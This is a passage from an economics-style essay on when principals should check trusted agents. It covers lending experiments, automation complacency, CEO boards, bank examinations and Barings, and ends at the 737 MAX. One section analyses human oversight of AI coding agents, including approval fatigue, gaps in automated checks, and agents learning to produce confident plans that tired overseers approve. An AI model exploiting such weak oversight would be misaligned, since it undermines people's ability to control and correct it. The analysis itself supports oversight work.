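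The argument is even stronger if the agent may be waiting for a large prize. With a 10% chance that he would betray her on any task worth a million, each check on such a task prevents an expected loss of 100,000. A long run of clean checks gives her little reason to check less, because it shows only how he behaves on large tasks when he expects a check.

But she has to know which tasks are dangerous. If more than about one in nine of the apparently small tasks could lose a million, the rare defect makes it worth checking all of them. Sorting the tasks also takes effort, and an agent who knows the dividing line can split a large transaction into several small ones. The check must also come before the harm and be able to reveal it, which an audit of Oz's returns would not do.

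A minimum rate of random checks lets the manager keep updating her beliefs about the agent, and random timing is often the cheapest way to deter neglect that leads to breakdowns. But these checks are slow to catch rare defects. If she checks 5% of tasks forever, at a cost of 0.05 per task, and the agent's ordinary fault rate rises to 5%, she will catch a fault about once in 400 tasks. If he has a defect that shows up once in 10,000 tasks, she will need 200,000 tasks on average to catch it. On average, she will miss 19 disasters before then, unless she hears about them some other way.

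Random checks also deter an agent only if he has enough to lose. If an analyst has 25 to lose, a 5% check rate stops him from skipping a source check. It would not stop a betrayal worth 500 to him, and neither would certain discovery afterwards, because he would lose only 25. The principal must also keep paying for checks that almost always find nothing, which is easiest if she has committed to them in advance.

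Capping the stakes works even when a check cannot reveal the danger. With the rare defect still 9.1% likely, limiting the possible loss on any task to 100,000 reduces the expected loss to 0.91, just below the cost of a check. But she gives up the work above that limit. If each task worth a million would have earned her 1,000, refusing it to avoid an expected loss of 9 makes little sense when a reliable check costs 1. Refusing makes more sense when no reliable check exists, or when the firm could not survive the loss. Biais and colleagues' contract has a similar drawback, because it keeps the operation smaller than it would be if the principal could observe the agent's care. A cap also keeps her from learning how the agent would behave above it, so a good record under the cap is a weak reason to lift it.

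Engineers sometimes limit how much they rely on a component rather than what it does. Littlewood and Strigini describe a guideline for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looks. If a plant needs a failure rate of one in ten million demands, other safeguards have to supply the remaining factor of a thousand.

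Those safeguards cost money, and they help less if they fail on the same cases. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous errors. If their misses were independent, one error in 10,000 would get past both. But suppose both reviewers catch the easy errors, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and each independently misses a tenth of the hard ones. Each still misses 1% overall, but one error in 1,000 gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program improved reliability by much less than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

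Caps on individual tasks also protect less when failures share a cause. If one defect affects ten tasks at once, each with a limit of 100,000, the manager can still lose a million, so she also needs a limit on the total she has entrusted to the agent at any one time.

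## Experiments on people who decide how much to check

To apply these models, a principal has to know what a check costs, what a missed fault costs and how likely a fault is. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set all three, work out the best policy and compare it with what people do. Few experiments have done this. Economists who tested reputation games fixed the players' payoffs but let them see every outcome for free. Psychologists who studied how people supervise machines gave their subjects other work to do at the same time, so that checking took attention away from it, but mostly reported how many faults the subjects missed.

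### Lending to a borrower who may default

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) turned Kreps and Wilson's model into a lending game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows how the borrower treated the earlier ones and decides whether to lend. A borrower who gets a loan either repays it or defaults. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but there is a small chance, which everybody knows, that this one earns more by repaying.

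Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reanalysed the data and reported the payoffs for the sessions in which that chance was 33%. A lender earned 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if he defaulted and earned 10 by refusing the loan. An opportunistic borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 if he got no loan. In the last round, a lender should therefore lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 110/140, or 79%. This threshold is the *q* of the trust game between the manager and the analyst, and the same steps give the rest of the equilibrium.

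| Loan | Reputation if he has always repaid | Chance that an opportunist repays | The same chance if lenders start out more trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 38% | 65% | 86% |
| 6 | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| 7 | 62% | 44% | 44% |
| 8 | 79% | 0% | 0% |

The players repeated the eight-loan game many times, and Camerer and Weigelt concentrated on the last two-thirds of each session, when people had learned the game. As the theory predicts, opportunists defaulted more often as the end approached. But they started defaulting later and repaid more often than the theory predicts. Lenders often lent about as much as the equilibrium requires, though some lent to a borrower who had already defaulted.

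Camerer and Weigelt attribute the extra repayment to a "homemade prior", a belief lenders may bring with them that some borrowers will repay even when defaulting pays better. If lenders believe this about 17% of the opportunists, their starting belief rises from 33% to about 45%, and the remaining opportunists can safely repay for one more round, as the last column shows. The estimate was close to 17% both in the 33% sessions and in others where the announced chance was 10%. Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions in which no borrower had a reason to prefer repaying, and again found about 17%.

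Each of these estimates uses only one round, the first in which many borrowers defaulted. Schmidt used all the rounds and measured a theory's fit by the share of moves that had to be treated as random. In the sessions without committed borrowers, the standard equilibrium predicts no lending. Even in the last third of those sessions, fitting this equilibrium to the data meant treating every move as random. With a homemade prior, the share fell to 19%.

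Lenders with a homemade prior may be right to expect extra honest borrowers, who repay when they don't have to. Schmidt compared a version of the model in which the lenders are wrong about these borrowers with one in which such borrowers exist in exactly the proportion the lenders expect. The second version better fitted the last third of both the 0% and the 10% sessions.

Lending after a default can also be sensible if people make mistakes. Suppose everybody believes that one move in ten is random, so that one in twenty is the opposite of what the player intended, and that opportunists intend to repay half the time. By Schmidt's formula, a default then cuts a borrower's reputation from 99% to 91%, or from 50% to 9%. In the last round, lending now makes sense only if the borrower's reputation is at least about 82%, so a lender should still lend to the borrower who started at 99% but not to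 the one who started at 50%.

### When the temptation changes

More strangely, the equilibrium predicts that lenders will lend less often when the borrower has less to gain by defaulting. From the fifth loan on, lenders have to randomise so that an opportunist is indifferent between repaying and defaulting. He gains 90 by defaulting instead of repaying, and being offered the next loan is worth 140 to him, so lenders should offer it 90/140 of the time, or 64%. If defaulting paid 100 instead of 150, he would gain 40 by defaulting and the next loan would be worth 90, so lenders should offer it 40/90 of the time, or 44%. The borrower's chance of repaying should stay the same, because it has to keep the lenders indifferent and their payoffs have not changed.

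Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested this. They first used the payoffs of the 33% sessions and got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt. They then reduced the opportunist's payoff from defaulting. According to Schmidt, the data contradicted both predictions. Neral and Ochs describe the response as the opposite of what the theory predicts. A homemade prior cannot explain this, and their data also implied a prior of a different size.

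Their game also differed from the original in that it had six loans instead of eight, the experimenters repaid automatically on behalf of committed borrowers, and one lender made all six decisions. As Schmidt points out, a lender who stays for the whole game might want to build his own reputation for lending until the first default. But these differences cannot easily explain why behaviour changed in the wrong direction when only the payoff changed.

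The inspection game between the manager and the analyst depends on the same reasoning. If the penalty for a skipped source check doubles from 25 to 50, she should read 2% of his reports instead of 4%, and he should still skip the check in 1% of them. Neral and Ochs's result is a reason to doubt that real managers and analysts would respond this way to the higher penalty, even if they behave roughly as the theory predicts at the original one.

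Other experiments also support the general idea of reputation more than the exact numbers the models predict. Schmidt describes a 1992 chain-store experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin in which players built reputations even when no chain had a reason to enjoy price wars, though they departed from the equilibrium in ways that homemade priors could not explain. Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2026) modelled firms that can repair a damaged reputation through reform. In their model, the chance to reform weakens a firm's incentive to behave well, but less so if professional managers run the firm. Their laboratory results went in the direction the model predicts.

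None of the lenders had to pay to find out what a borrower had done, so the lending experiments can show whether people trust a good record too much, but not whether they stop checking too soon.

### Watching a reliable machine

The evidence on checking comes mainly from aviation psychology. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

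The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, gives the two levels as 56.25% and 87.5%. Out of every 16 malfunctions, the system left seven to the participant at the low level and two at the high level.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. In a later experiment that Prinzel describes, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found the same effect, and moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not remove it.

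When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, however reliable the system was. So they could see the failures, and missed them only when other work competed for their attention. The experiment fits both the conclusion a psychologist might draw, that people have limited attention, and the one an economist might draw, that people check less when checking means giving up more of their other work.

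The group with the unreliable system is harder to explain. Its members had three and a half times as many failures to catch as the group with the reliable system, so they had more reason to keep looking. If people had cut back on checking because a good record justified it, this group should have cut back less. Yet according to Prinzel, the two groups did about equally badly. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded, in Prinzel's account, that the system's consistency mattered, not its reliability.

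A supervisor has reason to keep checking a system whose reliability keeps changing, as in the models of drifting ability. But the constantly unreliable system failed at least as often as the variable one at every stage, so a supervisor who knew this would have checked the constantly unreliable system at least as much.

Automatic systems in real cockpits are much more reliable than either of these. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether participants noticed a single failure over three sessions. At realistic levels of reliability, participants monitored poorly and got worse with experience. As reliability rose, they reported more trust and caught fewer failures. More complex displays also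 made monitoring worse.

In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) also compared individuals and found that those who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored less well overall. This correlation does not show that their trust was excessive, because people who correctly believe that a system seldom fails will also trust it more and look at it less.

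The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in both beginners and experts, and reports that simple practice does not overcome it. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. Automation bias means relying on a decision aid so heavily that one misses problems it did not flag or follows its bad advice. The review reports that instructions and training do not prevent this bias. But instructions might also fail with people who had already found a sensible balance between their tasks and saw no reason to change it.

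### How many misses are too many

Researchers had defined complacency in ways that assume the supervisor is making a mistake. Prinzel quotes a coding manual for aviation incident reports, in which complacency is based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". To apply this definition, an investigator has to know which assumptions would have been justified.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000, arguing that nobody can call a supervisor complacent without first working out how often he should have looked. A supervisor cannot watch several displays at once, so he may miss some failures even if he divides his attention in the best possible way. When he misses one, he was looking elsewhere, and that may have been the right place to look. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a passage in which they add that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator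 for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds. Each look at the gauge costs the operator 1, because it takes him away from steering, and each missed fault costs 100. If he looks exactly every ten seconds, he makes 180 looks in half an hour and catches everything. But if his other tasks interrupt him so that his looks come at random moments, some faults will appear and vanish between them. With *n* faults in half an hour and *r* looks, his total cost is then

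*r* + 100*n*e^(−*r*/180).

The table shows what share of the faults he misses if he chooses the best number of looks.

| Faults left by the automatic system in half an hour | Share missed with perfectly regular looks | Share missed with random looks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An operator who looks at random moments should look about 245 times if the system leaves seven faults, but only 19 times if it leaves two. With 19 looks he misses nine faults in ten, but any further look would cost more than it saved. Someone who saw only his detection rate would probably call him complacent. In the bottom row, 180 regular looks would cost more than the single fault they prevent, so he does best not to look at all.

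The example also shows why Moray and Inagaki point to design. If each fault stayed visible for a minute instead of ten seconds, the operator with two faults and random looks would do best to look about 57 times, and would miss only 15% of the faults without being any more conscientious.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and looked for the lowest. They found that the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, even though a more reliable system leaves fewer faults to find. Similarly, in the example above, an operator who can keep to a regular schedule should look every ten seconds whether the system leaves two faults or seven.

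Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others, so their monitoring was worse by this standard. But it became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them careless, their monitoring should have become less efficient as the automation's record of good performance grew. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore reject complacency as the explanation. The participants may still have been learning how to combine three tasks.

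A participant who looked at the automated display too seldom in the first session would fail the test for complacency used here, whether he was inexperienced or overconfident. But the reason matters for the remedy, because an inexperienced operator will improve with practice and an overconfident one may get worse.

Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience, which fits overconfidence better. But they were watching for much rarer failures, which also changes the best policy. Suppose there is one failure in three half-hour sessions, and catching it for certain takes a look every ten seconds. Those 540 looks are worthwhile only if missing the failure is more than 540 times as bad as having to look once. It could easily be that bad in an aircraft, but a participant in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, may reasonably decide that it isn't.

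Participants can also be too careful in a simulation. In *Decision making in avalanche terrain*, Gruber proposes a computer game to train ski guides, but expects players to guess that the game is trying to trick them and play it safe. He would therefore make players earn points for ambition and popularity by taking demanding trips and pleasing their clients, so that turning back has a downside, as it does on a real mountain.

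Aerossurance also describes Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to replace the word "complacency" with two ideas, failing to see a risk and seeing it correctly but choosing to accept it. People in these two situations can behave identically, but only those who failed to see the risk would change course on learning the true probability of a failure. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking participants how often they think the system fails and then telling half of them the true rate.

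### Checking the work of AI

People who check AI output face the same choice, although reading a document takes more effort than glancing at a gauge. In an early experiment, reported in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Some recruiters had help from a better AI and others from a worse one. Those with the better AI were less accurate, spent less time and effort on each application, and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a better AI gives people less incentive to stay attentive.

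A rational recruiter could produce this result. Suppose a correct assessment is worth 1, careful reading costs 0.12, and careful reading corrects 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, reading prevents an error in 16% of cases. That gain of 0.16 exceeds the cost, so the recruiter reads everything and is right 96% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, reading gains only 0.08, so he stops reading and is right 90% of the time. His accuracy falls by six percentage points, but his payoff after subtracting the cost of reading rises from 0.84 to 0.90 per application.

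The calculation changes if the recruiter bears the whole cost of reading but only half the cost of a wrong assessment. Reading is then worth only 0.08 to him even with the worse AI, so he never reads, although his employer would want him to. The recruiter is himself an agent of his employer, and his neglect is moral hazard, not a misjudgement of the AI. Researchers who record only accuracy and time cannot distinguish this from complacency or from a sensible decision to check less.

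Later work has begun to examine the consequences of errors. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025) is an eye-tracking experiment with 35 participants on how these consequences affect trust in AI. In the one-period rule, a person weighs the consequences of an error against the effort of looking. Eye tracking can show where people look, but without a value for that effort, nobody can say whether a participant looked too little.

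Measuring trust is also a poor substitute for measuring checking. Under the one-period rule, a participant who correctly believes that the AI makes a mistake in 2% of cases should never check if a mistake costs ten times as much as a check, but should always check if it costs a thousand times as much. His opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, so a questionnaire about trust could find no difference even though his checking should change completely.

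An experiment could separate these explanations by charging participants a known amount for each check and for each mistake they miss. Suppose a check costs 1, a missed mistake costs 100, and a participant has stopped checking after 98 clean outputs. With a flat prior, the rule of succession puts the chance of a mistake in the next output at 1 in 100, so the expected loss from not checking is 1, the same as the cost of a check. The experimenter then announces that missed mistakes will cost 10,000. The expected loss rises to 100, so a participant who stopped for economic reasons should start checking again at once. A participant who still doesn't check is relying on the record without regard to the stakes, as in a delegation ratchet. For a control group, the experimenter could raise both costs a hundredfold, which should leave checking unchanged.

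Rare mistakes are harder to study this way. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, a missed mistake costs 5,000, and a check costs 1. Each check prevents an expected loss of 5, so participants should check everything. But if each participant handles 100 outputs, about 90% of those who never check will see no mistake and finish with 100 more than those who checked everything. Experimenters can plant additional mistakes to get more failures to study, but participants who notice that mistakes are common have good reason to check more than they would at work.

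## Field data and case reports on trusted agents

Company boards, regulators and software developers have much more at stake than participants in a flight simulator, but outsiders rarely know what their checks cost or how many faults those checks missed. Field data are therefore fairly good evidence of whether principals reduce their checks on a proven agent, but much weaker evidence of whether they should.

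### Chief executives and their boards

A board of directors hires, monitors and can dismiss the chief executive, who in turn has a say in who joins the board. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) ask how such a board can still monitor him effectively. In their model, the board learns something about his ability from the company's results and can take the trouble to investigate further, which an independent board is more inclined to do. If he has performed exceptionally well, the board would struggle to find someone as good, so he can negotiate for less independent directors. If he has performed badly, he has little bargaining power and may lose his job.

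A successful chief executive receives lighter monitoring as a form of compensation, as the visa officer receives a lighter workload. In a later survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) report good evidence that boards become less independent over a chief executive's tenure, as the model predicts. They also warn that many findings about boards can be interpreted in two ways, because a weak board may be a mistake or may be the best arrangement available to a firm with a very successful chief executive. A law requiring stronger boards would help if the weak board was a mistake, but could harm the firm if it was the best arrangement available.

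Dikolli, Mayew and Nanda (2014), in *CEO tenure and the performance-turnover relation*, found that American chief executives become less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance the longer they serve. This may be because owners have learned how able they are, or because long tenure is a sign of weak governance. Among chief executives followed from their appointment, the evidence favoured the first explanation, since those who kept their jobs had run better-performing firms, whatever the firm's governance. Monitoring declined over a chief executive's tenure and increased again after a successor took over.

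The decline in dismissals does not by itself show that boards monitor less. Suppose half of new chief executives are weak, and that each year boards dismiss 10% of the weak ones and 2% of the strong ones. The overall dismissal rate starts at 6%. By the 17th year most of the weak ones have gone and the rate is 3.6%, although the boards monitor as closely as before.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, doubt that dismissals decline very much. Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so earlier researchers classified departures as forced or voluntary using rules that rely heavily on age, most of which treat a departure at retirement age as voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen instead measure the share of chief executives who leave when results are excellent, assume that the same share would leave whatever the results, and attribute any additional departures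 to performance. If 10% leave each year at the best-performing companies and 19% at poorly performing ones, then 10% of the chief executives who would otherwise have stayed at the poorly performing companies left because of poor results (0.09/0.90).

| Year in office | Departures classed as forced | Departures caused by performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 7 to 8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 17 or later | 1.0% | 5.3% |

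The rate of forced departures falls by more than three-quarters, and the rate of departures caused by performance by only a quarter.

Boards also don't seem to use the record as the simplest learning model predicts. That model treats ability as fixed, so a bad year long ago should count as much as a recent one, and each new result should count for less as the record grows. In the data, only the last three or four years matter, and boards respond to new results about as strongly in the tenth year as in the first. Jenter and Lewellen say this could fit a model in which a chief executive's ability, or his fit with the company, often changes a lot. A board would then have good reason to keep monitoring him, as in Holmström's model with drift.

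In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) studied the boards of American companies using records from 1918 to 2011. Board independence declines with a chief executive's tenure, and declines more after strong performance, as the bargaining model predicts. But the average decline is only 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a board of ten would replace one independent director with an insider about every 70 years.

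In the last 15 years of the data, companies with long-serving chief executives had less independent boards. This pattern came from differences between companies, because a given company's board did not become less independent as its chief executive stayed on. Such declines within companies disappeared after 2002, when the main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Long-serving chief executives then became more likely to chair the board, so they may have gained freedom from monitoring that way instead.

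Director independence is also a rough measure of monitoring. Graham and colleagues count a director as independent if he has never been an officer of the company and does not share the chief executive's surname. A director who owes his seat to the chief executive can pass this test and still be reluctant to challenge him.

Graham and colleagues tested whether powerful chief executives harm shareholders by studying share prices after chief executives died in office. Returns were about 3% higher when the chief executive had been powerful, meaning long-serving, chair of the board or the company's founder. In the bargaining model, a chief executive is powerful only if he is better than his likely replacement, so they read the higher returns as a sign of entrenchment. But the owner in Li and colleagues' model would also gain if the employee she had rewarded with freedom left. The share price could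 therefore rise after either a bad bargain or a good one whose benefits shareholders had already received.

### Banks and factories under inspection

American law lets regulators examine banks with good records less often. Examiners must generally visit a bank every 12 months, but they can wait 18 months if the bank is small enough, well capitalised and well rated, and if nobody has taken control of it in the past year. The longer interval thus depends on the bank's record, the stakes and whether control has changed. Research suggests that examination findings stop giving a useful picture of a bank after 18 to 36 months, or sooner if the bank is in trouble, which puts the 18-month interval at the short end of that range.

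Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the size limit to measure the effect of more frequent examinations. Banks just above and just below the limit are much alike, except that examiners must visit the larger ones more often. According to Sun's (2014) summary of the paper, more frequent examinations raised return on equity by reducing loan losses.

This is only an indirect test of earned trust, because the limit is based on a bank's size rather than its record. But badly rated banks must be examined every year whatever their size, so the limit matters mainly for banks with good records. The result therefore suggests that checks on those banks still had some value, though not necessarily enough to justify their cost. Emmons (2012), discussing an earlier version, pointed out that the evidence concerns small community banks and cannot be extended to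 large ones, whose failures would do the most damage.

Other studies examine cuts in supervision that banks had not earned through good conduct. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that banks responded to one such cut with riskier lending, faster growth and weaker capital. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent banks. The banks' earlier prudence had depended on supervision, so it was poor evidence of how they would behave without it.

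According to *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, shareholders lost value when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site surveillance of some banks. The banks' market value fell by 1% relative to the cost of replacing their assets, and they did more to manage their reported earnings. They also appear to have paid for additional internal audits, so total monitoring probably fell by less than the regulator's monitoring did. A researcher who counts only one principal's checks can miss this substitution.

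In the United States, regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act increase scrutiny after violations. A plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines until it resolves them. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of when plants invest in cleaner equipment. They used it to calculate that pollution damage would rise by 164% without this escalation if total fines stayed the same.

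A plant with a clean record therefore stands to lose lenient treatment, much as Diamond's borrowers stand to lose a good credit rating. The 164% is a model estimate, since nobody has tested removing the escalation. It supports lenient treatment that ends after serious violations, but not treatment that becomes more lenient with every clean year, because the benefit comes from the prospect of losing that leniency.

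### Programmers and coding agents

Some of the most detailed data on how checking varies with experience come from users of Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic, its maker, collected the data, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval and interrupt the agent if necessary.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to supervising the work and stepping in when needed.

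That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting. The experienced users may also differ from the new ones. The study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users always choose auto-approval and nobody changes habits. If that fifth are 2.7 times as likely as the others to become such heavy users, they make up 40% of the experienced group. Auto-approval would then be twice as common among experienced users even though no individual had come to trust the agent more.

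The switch to auto-approval could explain part of the increase in interruptions, because a user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. It is unlikely to explain all of it. If each method had a fixed interruption rate, the switch alone could produce the increase only if the rates were roughly 1% with manual approval and 21% with auto-approval. Experienced users probably interrupt more under at least one of the methods, perhaps because, as Anthropic suggests, they attempt harder tasks.

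Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users did not interrupt the other 91% of turns, and the data cannot show whether they were watching closely or were away.

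At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less makes sense when an agent improves, provided that its remaining failures are no more serious. But Claude, the underlying AI model, judged which tasks had succeeded, and usage data don't measure the harm that closer checking would have prevented.

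Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks have higher stakes, this is the opposite of what the one-period rule recommends. But a complex task can be harmless, and approving every step of a long one may be impractical.

The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly even as new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. The smooth growth also suggests that users did not resume close checking each time a new model replaced one they trusted, even though their checks of the old model were only limited evidence about the new one.

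Users who manually review permission requests in Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid participants by including a clearly dangerous command in one permission request during each coding session. Of these participants, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

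Checks this weak are worth making only if faults are common or very serious. The manager's break-even fault rate of 1% would rise to 7.4% if she caught only 13.6% of faults, and to 20% if she caught 5%. A user who knew she had become this inattentive might reasonably stop reading the requests. She might do better still with fewer, more important decisions. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

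A tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. Under the rule of succession, which assumes a flat prior, the chance that the next request is dangerous is 1 in 52. The decline within a session may therefore be rational, even though it looks like complacency and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". The testers also had little to lose from a bad command, because they were not working on their own projects. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her company's database.

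An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An agent may therefore be monitored more than before even when its user no longer approves each action, so approval figures after that date are a poor measure of how much people trust the agent.

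Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so differences in their work could explain the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

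In 2026, more than 100 contributors from AI companies, universities, civil society and government institutes in 13 countries agreed on a report about AI safety. Its companion volume on agents proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. It also ties human decisions to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. This matters more when losses are rare, because reliability then takes longer to demonstrate. By the rule of three, an agent needs about 30,000 actions without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, and its developer may replace the model before it gets there.

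Checking an agent less may also make the overseer worse at checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and skill the work requires. In the economic models from earlier sections, however, a principal who resumes checking after a long break is as good at it as before.

Suppose the manager catches 60% of faults when she reads reports regularly and 30% after a year of hardly reading. Her break-even fault rate rises from 1.7% to 3.3%. If the analyst's fault rate then climbs to 2.5%, reading his reports would be worthwhile if she were still in practice, but it isn't now, at least until she has retrained. A delegation ratchet can develop because the principal has become worse at catching faults, even if she knows that the agent has become less reliable.

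Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk when developers use human approval to train or evaluate an agent. A tired overseer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, and careful review becomes even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A person can judge a search result at leisure but has to follow an agent's series of actions as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their position paper presents no new data and relies partly on programmers' own accounts and on studies of other tasks. The results from Claude Code are mixed on whether people adapt, because experienced users interrupt more often, but testers missed more dangerous commands as a session went on.

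Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks and practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work. A principal could then measure what share of faults she catches, which she cannot learn from the agent's own errors if it rarely fails. They warn, however, that monitoring staff this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge them.

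### Barings and Nick Leeson

Official inquiries can reconstruct what each person knew and which checks failed, in far more detail than a large dataset can. But governments usually order them only after a disaster. If 1,000 banks each trusted a star trader too much and one bank collapsed, the inquiry would explain that collapse but not show how often such trust leads to one.

Barings, a London merchant bank, failed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, lost £827 million. He was betting on the Japanese market and hiding his losses in account 88888, while reporting low-risk profits from small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. In its 1995 report on the collapse, the Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated for the Bank of England, compared the profits he reported with his real results.

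| Period | Reported profit | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | –£21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | –£185 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | –£619 million |

Barings saw only the middle column, so Leeson looked like a star trader. But such large profits from a low-risk trade that other banks could copy should have raised suspicion. Leeson also sold options, which carried the same kind of hidden risk that Oz took.

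Barings lacked the most important check on Leeson from the beginning, because he ran both the trading and the back office that recorded and settled the trades. He therefore controlled the record of his own performance. Barings gave him both jobs in 1992, before he had any record as a trader in Singapore, so the arrangement cannot have been a reward for good results. His apparent success may explain why the bank was slow to end it. In 1994, its internal auditors warned that he could override the controls and recommended that he give up the back office, but they also noted how badly profits would suffer if he left. Barings had still not separated the two jobs when it collapsed. His superiors had little incentive to hurry, because their own bonuses depended partly on the bank's profits.

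Managers in London also failed to match the money they sent to Singapore, which reached £742 million by the end, with the trades it was meant to support. Either check would probably have exposed the hidden account, because an independent clerk would have seen it in the daily records, and a proper reconciliation would have shown that much of the money had no legitimate use. Reading more of Leeson's profit reports would have helped little, since he had invented the profits. Three-quarters of the losses came in the last two months, so acting on the auditors' advice as late as the end of 1994 would have prevented most of the damage.

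Banks normally needed the Bank of England's approval before they could have more than 25% of their capital at risk with a single counterparty, but one of the Bank's officials informally let Barings exceed this limit on the Osaka exchange. The Bank's supervisors thought well of Barings and its controls. This reputation reduced scrutiny of all of Barings, including an office the supervisors knew little about.

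### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a new flight-control function, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing employees had done much of the aircraft's certification work on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American law permits this, and the agency does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner itself.

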